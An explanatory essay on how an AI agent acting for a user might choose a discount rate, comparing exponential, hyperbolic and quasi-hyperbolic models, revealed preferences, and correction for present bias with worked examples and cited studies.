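# Which discount rate an AI agent should apply when acting for a principal

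## What a discount rate is and why an agent needs one

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit or cost loses weight for each year it lies in the future. Economists use discount rates to compare sums that arrive at different dates, as when a government decides whether a flood barrier is worth its cost. People make the same comparison when they save, borrow or put off a visit to the dentist, though few attach a number to it. An AI agent, a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, also has to make it when it buys, invests or plans. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, or simply the user when an individual is using the system.

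Suppose a user's heating system needs replacing, and the user leaves the choice to an agent. The agent can order an ordinary system or a better one that costs $7,500 more. The better one saves the user $500 a year for 20 years and avoids $20,000 of damage to other people in 100 years. Whether the agent should count that damage is disputed, but assume here that it should. All the sums are adjusted for inflation. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance on the subject, analysts likewise remove inflation before discounting. The user hasn't said how to weigh later costs and benefits against sooner ones.

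### Present value

A discount factor is the weight given to one unit that arrives after a stated delay. At a rate of 4%, the factor for one year is 1/1.04, or about 0.962, and each further year divides it by 1.04 again. The first year's $500 is worth $481 today, the tenth year's $338 and the twentieth year's $228. Each of these amounts is a present value, which is the future sum multiplied by its discount factor. The 20 years of savings have a total present value of about $6,795, which is about $705 less than the extra cost. At the same rate, the $20,000 of damage has a present value of about $396.

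Greaves's *Discounting for climate change*, a philosopher's survey of the economics, defines the discount factor for a future date as the most that anyone should give up today to gain one unit at that date. Because discounting compounds, small differences in the rate change the factor greatly over long delays. For a benefit a century away, the factor is about 0.37 at a 1% rate and about 0.05 at 3%.

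The agent can't avoid choosing a rate by leaving the savings undiscounted. Adding them up as they stand gives $10,000 against $7,500, but this applies a discount rate of zero, which is as much a choice as 4%. A payback rule doesn't avoid the problem either. An agent that buys whatever repays its cost within ten years gives full weight to savings in year ten and none to savings in year eleven, and it would refuse the better system, which takes 15 years to repay. If the agent asks the user, the user has to make the same choice, since any answer also implies a rate.

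If only the savings matter, an agent that orders the better system acts as if the discount rate were below about 2.9%, and an agent that turns it down acts as if the rate were higher. A single choice therefore gives only an upper or lower bound on the rate. To get an exact figure, economists look for two options between which a person is indifferent. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), the standard review of the evidence on how people discount, gives an example close to the heating case. Someone is indifferent between a cheap appliance and an efficient one that costs $100 more and saves $20 a year for ten years. That person's discount rate is 15.1%, the rate at which the ten years of savings are worth $100 today.

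A discount rate can also be inferred from a language model's choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire about smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. Their answers implied discount rates one-eighth to one-fifth as high as those of a human comparison group.

### Constant and falling rates

So far the rate has been the same in every year. This is exponential discounting, and its discount factor after t years is

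D(t) = 1/(1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly rate. Paul Samuelson put the formula at the centre of economics in 1937. He did not offer it as a guide to how people should choose, and as Frederick and colleagues recount, he called the assumption that people behave this way "completely arbitrary". It caught on largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest. It does have one property that matters a great deal for planning. If someone prefers one dated outcome to another, pushing both back by the same amount of time leaves the preference unchanged, so a plan made today still looks right when its date arrives.

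People's answers to questions about money do not fit a constant rate. Richard Thaler asked subjects in 1981 how much they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. By Frederick and colleagues' calculation, these imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. A curve with this shape is hyperbolic discounting, steep for short delays and shallow for long ones:

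D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

A larger k means more impatience. The discount rate between year t and the next year is k/(1 + kt), which falls as t grows. If k is 0.25, the rate is 25% over the first year and about 7% between the tenth year and the eleventh.

Economists more often work with a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It leaves the present at full weight and multiplies everything later by one extra penalty, β:

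D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β/(1 + r)^t for every later date

The penalty β measures present bias. When β = 1, the formula is exponential again. Economists usually write the yearly factor 1/(1 + r) as δ, so the model is also called "beta-delta". *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a later review of the field, gives typical estimates of β well below 1 and δ close to 1. On those figures, most of the impatience is a preference for now over any later date.

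The weights below show how far the three curves part company.

| Delay | Exponential, 4% | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 week | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.699 |
| 1 year | 0.962 | 0.800 | 0.673 |
| 10 years | 0.676 | 0.286 | 0.473 |
| 20 years | 0.456 | 0.167 | 0.319 |
| 100 years | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.014 |

Whether the hyperbolic or the exponential chooser is more patient depends on the delay. The hyperbolic chooser looks far less patient at ten years but gives nearly twice as much weight to the damage a century away.

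The evidence for a rate that keeps falling is weaker than Thaler's figures suggest. When Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across studies and left out those with horizons of a year or less, the decline disappeared. That fits a single drop near the present better than a hyperbolic decline over many years. They also report an experiment by Daniel Read in which people discounted a two-year period more in total when it was split into three eight-month intervals, with roughly the same rate for each interval. Splitting time into shorter intervals may therefore produce some of the apparent impatience.

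Falling discount rates lead to preference reversals. Suppose the user with β = 0.7 and a yearly rate of 4% is offered $100 today or $110 in a week. The $110 is worth 0.7 × $110, less a few cents for the week's delay, or about $77, so the user takes the $100. If both offers are delayed by a year, to $100 in 52 weeks or $110 in 53, β reduces the value of both. They are now worth about $67 and $74, so the user prefers to wait for the $110. But if the user may choose again after 52 weeks, the $100 is available immediately and the user takes it, even though only the date has changed. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

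Researchers have found the pattern in people and in pigeons, but Frederick and colleagues point out that the human studies asked subjects both questions at the same sitting. The studies did not bring anyone back a month later to see whether they changed course. Inferring that people would change course therefore requires assuming that they will discount next month as they do now.

The reversal makes it risky for an agent to infer a rate from a single choice. An exponential discounter who takes $100 today over $110 in a week must have a rate above 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. If the agent applied that rate to the heating system, all 20 years of savings would be worth less than $4. The same user's choice about weeks 52 and 53 is compatible with a rate of 4% a year.

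### Money, welfare and risk

Even a patient user may discount money, such as the heating savings, at 4%, because money can earn a return. Suppose the $7,500 is in an account that pays 4% after inflation. The user could leave it there, withdraw $500 every year for 20 years, and still have about $1,544 at the end. If only the savings counted, someone who cared about every year of life equally would therefore turn down the better system.

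Discounting welfare, unlike discounting money, means giving less weight to the same comfort or pain because it comes later. The rate is called pure time preference, written ρ. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, made this distinction in 1928 in a passage that Ericson and Laibson quote. A person who can borrow or lend at some rate must discount money at that rate, whatever their attitude to future welfare, because they can always exchange a sum now for a sum later. Strictly speaking, models of present bias are about pleasures and pains, so a choice between $100 and $110 a week later can represent a choice between pleasures only if the user spends the money when it arrives. For a user with plenty in the bank, the extra $10 outweighs any benefit of having $100 a week earlier.

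If people grow richer, an extra dollar in the future also adds less to welfare, because it goes to someone who needs it less. This effect is separate from pure time preference (ρ). The Ramsey formula, the usual way to build a social discount rate, adds the two together.

Risk is a separate reason to discount. The user may sell the house, which would end the savings. A 2% chance of a sale each year lowers the present value of the expected savings at 4% from $6,795 to about $5,680, just as a higher discount rate would. An agent can account for this risk in either the rate or the forecast of savings, but doing both would count it twice.

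Risk can even produce choices that look like present bias. Ericson and Laibson describe a chooser who is perfectly patient but does not know how likely a promised reward is to fall through. The longer the promise survives, the safer it probably was from the start, so this chooser applies a high rate to short delays and a lower one to long delays. The resulting discount curve looks hyperbolic, but the chooser has no self-control problem and no use for a commitment device. An agent that tried to correct this user's apparent short-sightedness would be overriding a sensible response to uncertainty.

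Official rates often combine several of these factors in one number. HM Treasury's standard rate of 3.5% consists of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic and other systemic risks, and 2% for the expected growth in people's consumption. For effects on health and life, the Treasury leaves out the 2% and uses 1.5% because, in its view, an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. An agent that used 3.5% for a decision about a user's health would be discounting for consumption growth where the Treasury does not.

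### Whose future it is

In the heating case, the user both pays the $7,500 and collects the $500 a year. A user who gives little weight to the savings in year 15 makes that choice for their own older self. The $20,000 of damage falls on other people, who had no part in the decision. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting the welfare of people who will be alive later, because writers on the subject often conflate the two.

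Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the quasi-hyperbolic formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and economists later applied it to a single person's struggle with temptation. The same β of 0.7 represents limited altruism in the original use and a lapse of self-control in the later one. An argument for correcting the lapse does not automatically justify correcting the limited altruism.

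Some of the "other people in the future" are already alive. Almost everyone the damage would affect in 100 years has yet to be born, but many of those it would affect over 30 or 50 years are children now. *“Future generations” are already here*, a 2012 post on the blog Crooked Timber, applies this to a social rule with pure time preference. At ρ = 3% and 25 years between generations, the rule values the lifetime welfare of people over 50 about twice as highly as their children's and four times as highly as their grandchildren's, even though many members of all three generations are alive at the same time.

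### The main positions

Two of the positions on which rate an agent should apply start from the user's choices. One is that the agent should apply the rate those choices reveal, because the money and the life are the user's. The other is that it should correct that rate for short-sightedness the user would reject on reflection.

Others would have the agent use a social discount rate, the kind governments apply to effects on society over time, instead of the user's own. This rate could come from ethical judgments about how much future welfare counts and how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. Or it could be the market return on capital, since a project that earns less than the next best investment leaves people with less than they could have had. New Zealand Treasury (2024) describes these as the common ways to set a public rate. Some official rates already move with the market.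 In *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, Vought reminded US federal agencies that the White House budget office updates certain rates when its interest-rate and inflation assumptions change. Britain's Treasury asked Freeman and Groom (2026), for their *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, to weigh the evidence for keeping its welfare-based rate against the evidence for switching to one based on returns.

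The remaining position is that the agent should use different discount rates for the different people a decision affects, so the user's $500 a year and the strangers' $20,000 need not be discounted at the same rate.

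## Following the time preferences a user's choices reveal

The main reason to use the user's own discount rate is that the user pays for the heating system and lives with it. People who delegate their shopping generally want what they would have bought themselves with more time to look. Revealed preference is the economists' term for what a person's choices, rather than their words, imply they want. An agent that follows revealed preference infers from the user's past choices how they trade sooner against later, and applies the same rate to new choices.

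Copying the user's own rate also accounts for differences between people that a common rate would ignore. A user with credit card debt at 22% saves 22% a year on every dollar repaid, so they have good reason to turn down a heating system that returns about 2.9%. An 80-year-old user may not expect to still live in the house in year 15. Where prices rise by 50% a year, $550 in twelve months buys what about $367 buys now, so a user can choose $500 today without being impatient. Users know these circumstances and already allow for them when they choose, even if the agent doesn't know about them.

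Two users in identical circumstances may still discount differently, and it is hard to show that the steeper discounter is making a mistake. Frederick and colleagues consider the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument the most compelling one for giving less weight to one's own later welfare. A person's hopes, plans and attachments change over the years, and the one who collects the savings in year 20 may share little with the one who set them aside. If what matters in survival holds to a lesser degree, Parfit wrote, "it cannot be irrational to care less". To see whether people discount for this reason, Shane Frederick compared their discount rates for money with how similar they felt to themselves five years earlier or later, and found no relation. The finding doesn't refute Parfit's claim, which is about what is reasonable, but an agent can't assume that an impatient user has Parfit's reason.

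An agent that overrides a user's time preferences also has to substitute someone else's judgement. If that judgement is the developer's, the agent applies one idea of prudence to every customer, including those it doesn't fit. A developer that earns a percentage of its customers' savings would have a motive to conclude that they save too little.

### What people choose when the money is real

An agent that copies a user's discount rate needs evidence of what that rate is, and the US armed forces have twice produced good evidence of people's discount rates. Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, studied the cuts of the early 1990s, when more than 65,000 people leaving the forces chose between a lump sum and a stream of payments. Under the terms given in *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments* (Horowitz, Tate and Warner, 2017), someone with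 ten years' service and basic pay of $30,000 could take $45,000 at once or $625 a month for 20 years, a total of $150,000. The two offers are worth the same at a nominal discount rate of about 17%. Most people took the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion. Pleeter and Warner's estimates of individual rates range from zero to over 30% and vary with education, age and number of dependents, among other things.

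Horowitz and colleagues report average discount rates of more than 10% for officers and more than 30% for enlisted personnel. Elsewhere they give the study's overall mean as 12 to 13% after inflation, which is hard to reconcile with an enlisted average above 30%.

A later choice implied much lower discount rates. Between 2001 and 2007, personnel in their fifteenth year of service could take a more generous pension, or a less generous one plus $30,000 in cash. Their decisions implied average rates after inflation of 4.3% for officers and 7.2% for enlisted personnel. Horowitz and colleagues think the circumstances explain much of the gap. The earlier cuts came suddenly, in a recession with unemployment above 8%, and people about to lose their pay needed cash. The people who later chose between pensions were not changing careers at the same time. An agent that learned a soldier's rate in 1992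 and still applied it ten years later would have been using a rate that reflected the pressure of losing a job in a recession.

The military case also shows how a revealed rate can work against the person it describes. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2016, Congress let future retirees exchange part of their pension for a lump sum and told the Pentagon to calculate it using military personnel's average discount rates. A pension of $10,000 a year for 20 years is worth about $156,000 at 2.5%, the military retirement fund's expected return after inflation. At 6.99%, the rate the Pentagon chose, it is worth about $106,000. The more impatient personnel are, the smaller the lump sum the government has to offer. Military Times, in *What price retirement* (2015), had already objected to an official commission's use of 12.7%. The commission valued a typical sergeant's retirement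 package at about $201,000, while the Defense Department put the same retiree's lifetime retirement income at about $1.1 million.

An agent acting for the retiree should therefore not reveal the retiree's discount rate to the other side of the deal, and should not always use that rate to value money. At 12.7%, the $10,000 pension is worth only about $72,000, so an agent using that rate would sell it for $80,000. But if a bank would lend against the pension at 5%, the retiree could raise about $125,000 and spend it just as soon. The agent should first get the best price the market offers, then use the retiree's impatience only to decide when to spend the proceeds.

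### Differences between people and between questions

Soldiers are an unusual group, but other people are impatient too. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, questioned 13,629 people in 61 countries. American participants first chose between $500 at once and $550 in twelve months, and participants elsewhere saw comparable sums in their own currency, about a tenth of average monthly household income. For those who took the $500, the later sum rose to $600 and, if they still wouldn't wait, to $750. For those who chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Ruggeri and colleagues combined these answers with others into a score from 0, the most patient, to 19. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina.

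Differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in scores, so an agent that guessed a user's rate from their nationality would usually guess badly. National averages do carry some information. The index of patience in *Universal time preference*, estimated from many studies, correlates at 0.89 across 76 countries with the patience measure from one international survey, though some of that agreement may come from overlap in the data. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people discounted more where inflation and inequality were high, and that wealthier people discounted less, except at the very top. They call a preference for sooner money in a bad financial environment rational, which supports the case for an agent copying it. However, the choices in their study were hypothetical.

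Present bias varies just as much. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all using a method in which subjects divide a budget between an earlier and a later date instead of choosing one. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates differed widely between studies. They differed mainly by whether the reward was money or something else, though that effect weakened once Imai and colleagues corrected for a modest tendency to over-report present bias. An agent that assumed an average β for every user would misjudge how present-biased many of them are.

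Even for one person, the measured rate depends heavily on the question. Thaler found that rates varied with the amount of money about as much as with the delay, which the first section covered. His respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000. As simple yearly rates, these are 300%, 40% and 33%. When he asked how much people would pay to put off a traffic fine, the rates were much lower than for gains. In many studies, a substantial proportion of people would rather take a loss at once than wait for it.

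The wording of a choice also affects the discount rate it reveals, even when the goods and the delay are the same. In an experiment by George Loewenstein that Frederick and colleagues describe, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. A shopping agent that asked how much faster delivery is worth would therefore infer a lower rate for the same user than if it asked what discount would make slower delivery acceptable.

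Some choices suggest negative discounting. Most subjects in another study preferred a job whose wage rose over time to an otherwise identical job with a flat or falling wage. Shane Frederick asked 228 people to compare extra pleasant days at work in different years, and on average they were indifferent between 20 this year, 21 next year and 40 in five years. Those answers imply an annual discount rate of 5% over one year and 15% over five, the reverse of the hyperbolic pattern.

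Frederick and colleagues observe that if people discount different things at different rates, economists would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference". An agent could similarly use one rate for bills, another for small purchases and another for retirement savings, since a user's habits with takeaway meals are poor evidence about how they would choose a heating system. It would then copy the user more faithfully, but with fewer past choices behind each estimate.

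### Inferring a rate from behaviour

To estimate a rate for the category it has chosen, the agent first collects the user's choices between something sooner and something later, and adjusts them for inflation and any known risk of non-payment. Each choice then gives an upper or lower bound on the rate. A user who takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but would wait for $600, has a rate between 10% and 20%.

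Real choices contradict one another, so the agent also needs a model of error. A common one makes the better option more likely without making it certain:

P(sooner) = 1/(1 + e^(α(L − S)))

S is the sooner sum, L is the present value of the later one at the rate under test, and α sets how reliably the user picks the option worth more. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that rates of 5% and 15% are equally likely, and sets α at 0.05 per dollar. At 5%, the $550 is worth about $524 today, and the chance that the user takes the $500 is about 23%. At 15%, it is worth about $478, and the chance is about 75%. If the user takes the $500, the agent should raise its probability for the 15% rate to about 76%. A second choice of the same kind should raise it to about 91%.

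To infer a discount rate from a user's choices, the agent has to assume a formula for discounting, and there are many. The *survey of time preference delay discounting models* includes a "cheat sheet" that sets out the mathematics of its candidates. The agent also has to assume it knows how much the user values each option, apart from when it arrives. That is reasonable for $550 but not for an hour of exercise, because a user who skips the gym may discount the benefits steeply or may hate exercise.

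This problem arises constantly in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers people's goals from their behaviour. Its methods represent goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action or outcome. To recover the rewards, the researcher must either fix the discount factor in advance or estimate it at the same time. Most methods assume exponential discounting.

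*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to relax that assumption. Its program models many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount (the k of the hyperbolic formula), how often they err, and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. It then calculates which of them would have been most likely to act as the observed person did.

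Evans and colleagues tested their program on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. One walker heads for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In a set of three walks, the person ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the detour. A simple count suggests a preference for donuts, and a model without time inconsistency has to treat the café visit as an error. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because someone who liked donuts more would have had no reason to take the detour. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed. Both figures are close to an even split, and human opinion was the only standard of correctness. The detour can also be ambiguous. When judges didn't know what the walker believed, many explained it by supposing that the walker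 wrongly thought a noodle shop was open.

More data would not always settle such cases, as Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They illustrate the underlying inconsistency with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a value of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30. Each happens one step after the last, and the user discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, and the user wants to go ahead. At the gym door, exercise has full weight and its results half weight, so going in is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and the user would now rather go home.

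Skalse and Abate define three ways of acting on such preferences. A resolute user sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naïve user buys it expecting to exercise, but goes home instead. A sophisticated user foresees going home, so doesn't buy it. With exponential discounting, all three would do the same thing.

Suppose a second user gets no benefit from exercise. For this user, owning a membership is worth 1, exercising is worth −1, and the results are worth 0. The values of buying and going in are then 1 and −1, the same as for the naïve user, so both buy a membership and go home. Under the error model above, they would also make the same mistakes equally often. But an agent planning for them with little or no discounting should send the naïve user to exercise and leave the second user alone. Skalse and Abate show that in nearly every environment, some pair of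 reward functions produces the same behavior but calls for different actions from the agent, even with unlimited observation. The exception is when the agent's discount factor for the first step matches the user's.

The theorem is a bigger problem for an agent that tries to correct the user than for one that copies, because the ambiguity matters when the agent learns rewards under the user's discounting and then plans with a different discount function. An agent that keeps both the user's discounting and the user's way of acting on it sends both people home, where they would have gone anyway. But which rewards are indistinguishable depends on the environment, so the copying agent is safe only in situations like those in which it observed the user.

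Fitting the user's true discount curve may not be worth the effort. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, simulated people who discount hyperbolically and are working toward a goal, such as finishing physical therapy, with a distraction closer than the goal. At each step, an agent decided whether to send a reminder that made the person more far-sighted. It could model the person's discounting as hyperbolic, or as exponential with a discount factor of 1/(1 + k) per step, which matches the hyperbolic curve for the first step.

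Across 1,000 small random worlds, the exponential agent did better when it had to learn how each world worked along the way. The hyperbolic agent predicted people's valuations more accurately but more often failed to send a reminder when the person needed one. When given the true workings of the world, the hyperbolic agent performed about as well as an ideal agent, so its failures came from combining a model sensitive to errors with poor early data.

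This result is about nudging, and the exponential model worked partly because it tends to overstate impatience. An agent that copies the user's time preferences needs to avoid that error. If each step is a year and k is 0.25, the hyperbolic user values the heating system's 20 years of savings at about $3,385, but an exponential model with a constant rate of 25% a year values them at about $1,977. Moore and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows k, and left preference reversals out of the simulation.

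### Past choices or written instructions

The agent could avoid much of this inference by asking users to describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two approaches in an experiment on risk rather than time. Its 267 subjects chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 similar choices. One agent, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, was given a subject's earlier choices and correctly predicted 74% of the later ones. Another was given only the written instructions and predicted 71%, and a third, given no information about the subject, predicted 65%.

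Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they weren't easy ones that nearly everyone would answer alike. The instructions seem to have fallen short because people describe their preferences badly, since accuracy rose to 73% when Claude wrote the description from a subject's choices. The choices worked better for 46% of subjects and the instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Subjects were poor judges of which worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not reliably better than chance.

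These results are encouraging for an agent that copies its user's choices, since a few well-chosen decisions may reveal more than a paragraph of self-description. It is unclear whether they also apply to time preferences. Ellis and Huang scored their agents against subjects' later choices, which makes sense if people have stable preferences but struggle to put them into words. But a user who writes "save more" and then spends may have stated the preference accurately and acted against it. Ellis and Huang name present bias as a case where a person's true preferences may be unclear, which makes it hard to say what an accurate agent would do.

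Whether an agent follows a user's choices or their instructions can also depend on the model. When an agent saw both and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the subject's instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If the same held for saving, a user's retirement contributions could depend on which company's model the agent runs on.

### A user with no single rate

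A user with time-inconsistent preferences has no single discount rate for an agent to copy. An agent that claims to copy such a user's rate favors the preferences the user has at one particular time over those the user has at other times.

Defenders of copying the user's revealed time preferences can reply that the agent should follow the user's current instructions. Only the present user can give or withdraw consent, and an earlier self has no obvious right to bind a later one. The user may also have new information. Someone who cancels a transfer may have just received a vet's bill, and an agent that refused to cancel it would be withholding the user's own money based on a guess.

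A savings plan shows the limits of the reply. Suppose a user can pay $300 into a retirement account each monthly payday, and the employer adds $75 to each payment. The user spends whatever isn't saved and has a β of 0.7. The user also discounts at 4% a year, which the account's return exactly offsets. A week before payday, both options are in the future, so β applies to both. Spending is worth $210 and saving $262.50, so the user tells the agent to schedule the payment. On payday, spending is worth the full $300 and saving is still worth $262.50, so the user cancels. After a year, the agent has carried out 12 instructions to save and 12 to cancel. The account is empty, and the user has missed $900 in employer contributions.

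Nobody overrode the user, so the agent did its job if authority is all that matters. But the rule favours the user who spends over the user who plans, because payday always comes after the planning. In Skalse and Abate's terms, the agent has made the user naïve, because it adopts the plan to save each month and then abandons it on payday. More data wouldn't help an agent that fits one constant rate to all 24 instructions. It would see a user who favours saving half the time, apparently at random, even though the date predicts every choice.

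The user might notice the pattern and tell the agent, a week ahead, to ignore any cancellation on payday. Like the walker's detour around the donut shop, this instruction is also a choice, so an agent that relies on revealed preference has to count it as evidence. But under the rule of following the present instruction, the user can revoke it on payday like any other instruction. Whether the agent should hold the user to it depends on whether the payday choice is an error, and the agent can't tell that from the choices alone.

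The rule also leaves much to the agent's judgment. The agent makes many decisions without fresh instructions, because the user delegated to avoid giving them. When it does ask, it chooses when. If it asks for final confirmation a week before payday and the payment then goes through, this user saves $3,600 in a year and collects the $900. If it asks on payday, the user saves nothing. The agent follows the user's choice in both cases, but it can't tell from the user's past behaviour which day is the right one to ask.

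## Correcting for present bias on the user's behalf

An agent that serves the user's considered preferences (what they want on reflection, away from immediate temptation) would ask about the retirement payment a week before payday. On every day but payday, this user wants the payment to go through.

The agent takes the user's tastes, circumstances and long-run patience as given and corrects only for the extra weight the user gives the present, so it doesn't need its own view of how much people should save. If a user would, on reflection, rather travel now than retire early, the agent follows that preference.

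### The long-run criterion

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) gave this view its standard form in *Doing It Now or Later*. They imagine the person at a date before any of the choices, with no reason to favour one later moment over another. Under their long-run criterion, the better outcome is the one the person would prefer at that date. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, this means setting β to 1 and leaving the yearly discount rate unchanged.

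Their example is a person with a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays and no money for a ticket. The films improve each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person's β is 0.5, so they halve the value of any later film, and they don't otherwise discount. With β set to 1, they would wait for the film worth 13. A naïve person plans to do the same. On the first two Saturdays they value the last film at 6.5, which is more than the 3 or 5 they could have that day, so they wait. On the third Saturday they can have a film worth 8, which is more than 6.5, so they use the coupon.

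A sophisticated person does even worse. They know they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would be choosing between 5 now and 8 a week later, which is worth 4 to them, and they would take the 5. Knowing this, on the first Saturday they choose between 3 now and 5 a week later, worth 2.5, and take the 3. An agent that held the coupon and applied the long-run criterion would book the film worth 13. Both people would agree to that on the first Saturday, and neither would object until the third.

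Self-knowledge helps more when the task is unpleasant. Suppose the person must miss one of the four films to write a report. The naïve person puts it off until the last Saturday and misses the best film, while the sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that with immediate costs, even a slight present bias can badly hurt a naïve person but not a sophisticated one. With immediate rewards, a slight bias can badly hurt the sophisticated person instead. So an agent that knew only a user's β couldn't tell how much help the user needed.

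Other economists had used a stricter test, under which one outcome is better only if the person prefers it at every date. The film worth 13 passes this test against the film worth 3 but fails against the film worth 8, because on the third Saturday the person prefers the film worth 8. O'Donoghue and Rabin object that a contrary preference at a single date can block a ranking that holds at almost every other date. In *Present Bias* (2015), they concede that economists have no agreed criterion, but they expect the long-run criterion to prevail, partly because the two tests so often agree.

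Correcting for present bias doesn't always change the decision. If the user with β = 0.7 and a yearly rate of 4% had to cut today's spending to buy the better heating system, its savings would be worth about $4,757 to them. With β set to 1, the savings would be worth $6,795, still less than the $7,500 cost.

If the user pays from savings, present bias may play no part. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the price of a purchase usually comes out of later spending, regardless of when payment is due. The cost and the benefit then both fall in the future, so β reduces them equally and cancels out. A user who declines the purchase has some other reason, and an agent that blamed present bias would be correcting the wrong thing. Present bias is easier to see in things people consume immediately. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* describe an experiment in which 60% of very thirsty subjects chose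 juice immediately over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, 30% chose the smaller amount.

### Discounting as poor foresight

People may also neglect the future because they can't see it clearly. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a chooser who cares about every year equally but has to guess how good or bad later events will be. The chooser imagines the event, knows that the imagined version is unreliable, and so adjusts it towards the average for events of that kind. The further off the event, the less reliable the imagined version and the larger the adjustment. On average, the resulting estimate is

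estimate = m + D(t) × (u − m), with D(t) = 1/(1 + N(t)/V)

Here u is the event's true value, m is the average true value of events of its kind, V is the variance of those true values, and N(t) is the variance of the error in imagining an event t years away. If m is zero, the estimate is u multiplied by D(t), just as if the chooser were discounting. If N(t) grows in proportion to t, D(t) becomes the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt), where k is the error variance added each year, divided by V.

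Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving would mean a loss of 2 and hitting the pothole a loss of 4, but the average pothole causes a loss of only 1. With V at 1 and N at 9, D is 0.1, and the driver's estimate of the loss from hitting this pothole is on average 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. That is less than the loss from swerving, so the driver stays on course and hits it. The driver does this because the estimate is too low, not because they care less about damage a few seconds away.

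Likewise, if a user's k of 0.25 comes entirely from poor foresight, cutting the error variance to a quarter of its current level would lower k to 0.0625. If dollars measure welfare and m is zero, the user now values the heating system's 20 years of savings at about $3,385. Without any change in preferences, the same user would value them at about $6,351 with the lower error variance and at the full $10,000 with perfect foresight.

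An agent with a good forecast of energy prices therefore has little reason to copy this user's k. Doing so would mark down the agent's forecast for errors that only the user makes. The agent should start from its best estimate of the savings and discount only for reasons that still apply, such as the 4% the money could earn elsewhere.

An agent would not find the problem by looking at the user's past choices. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fits a discounting model to this kind of chooser will recover the discount curve D(t), even though the chooser doesn't discount. An agent that infers a discount rate from behaviour could make the same mistake.

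Better foresight can lead an agent to give a future event less weight than the user does. A pleasant event that is less pleasant than most of its kind looks better from a distance than it will turn out to be, so an agent that foresaw a dull holiday would give it less weight.

Several findings fit the view that poor foresight can produce impatient behaviour. Monkeys choosing between abstract options on a screen behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, but they hardly discounted at all when the same delays were part of a foraging task. People with higher IQ scores tend to discount less, and people who have to think for an hour before dividing up a task choose more patiently. A programme that explained to older workers what they would gain by claiming their US state pension later had reduced early retirement by four percentage points one year later. None of this shows that poor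 foresight explains most impatience, and Gabaix and Laibson expect it to operate alongside true present bias.

The agent's advantage also depends on what it is forecasting. It may predict a gas bill better than the user can, but know less than the user does about how much they will mind a cold bedroom.

### Whether people want correction

People who know they will give in to temptation have a reason to use, and perhaps pay for, commitment devices, which are arrangements that limit their own later choices. People who are impatient only because they forecast badly lack this reason, since they expect to know more when the time comes. Demand for commitment devices is therefore evidence about both why people are impatient and whether they want help.

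Gabaix and Laibson find little demand for commitment devices in markets. Personal trainers and apps that block websites are the usual examples, and few people use them. A mortgage forces its holder to save, but only as a by-product of the loan. Experimenters have persuaded people to accept commitments, but most of these experiments found only weak demand and little or no willingness to pay.

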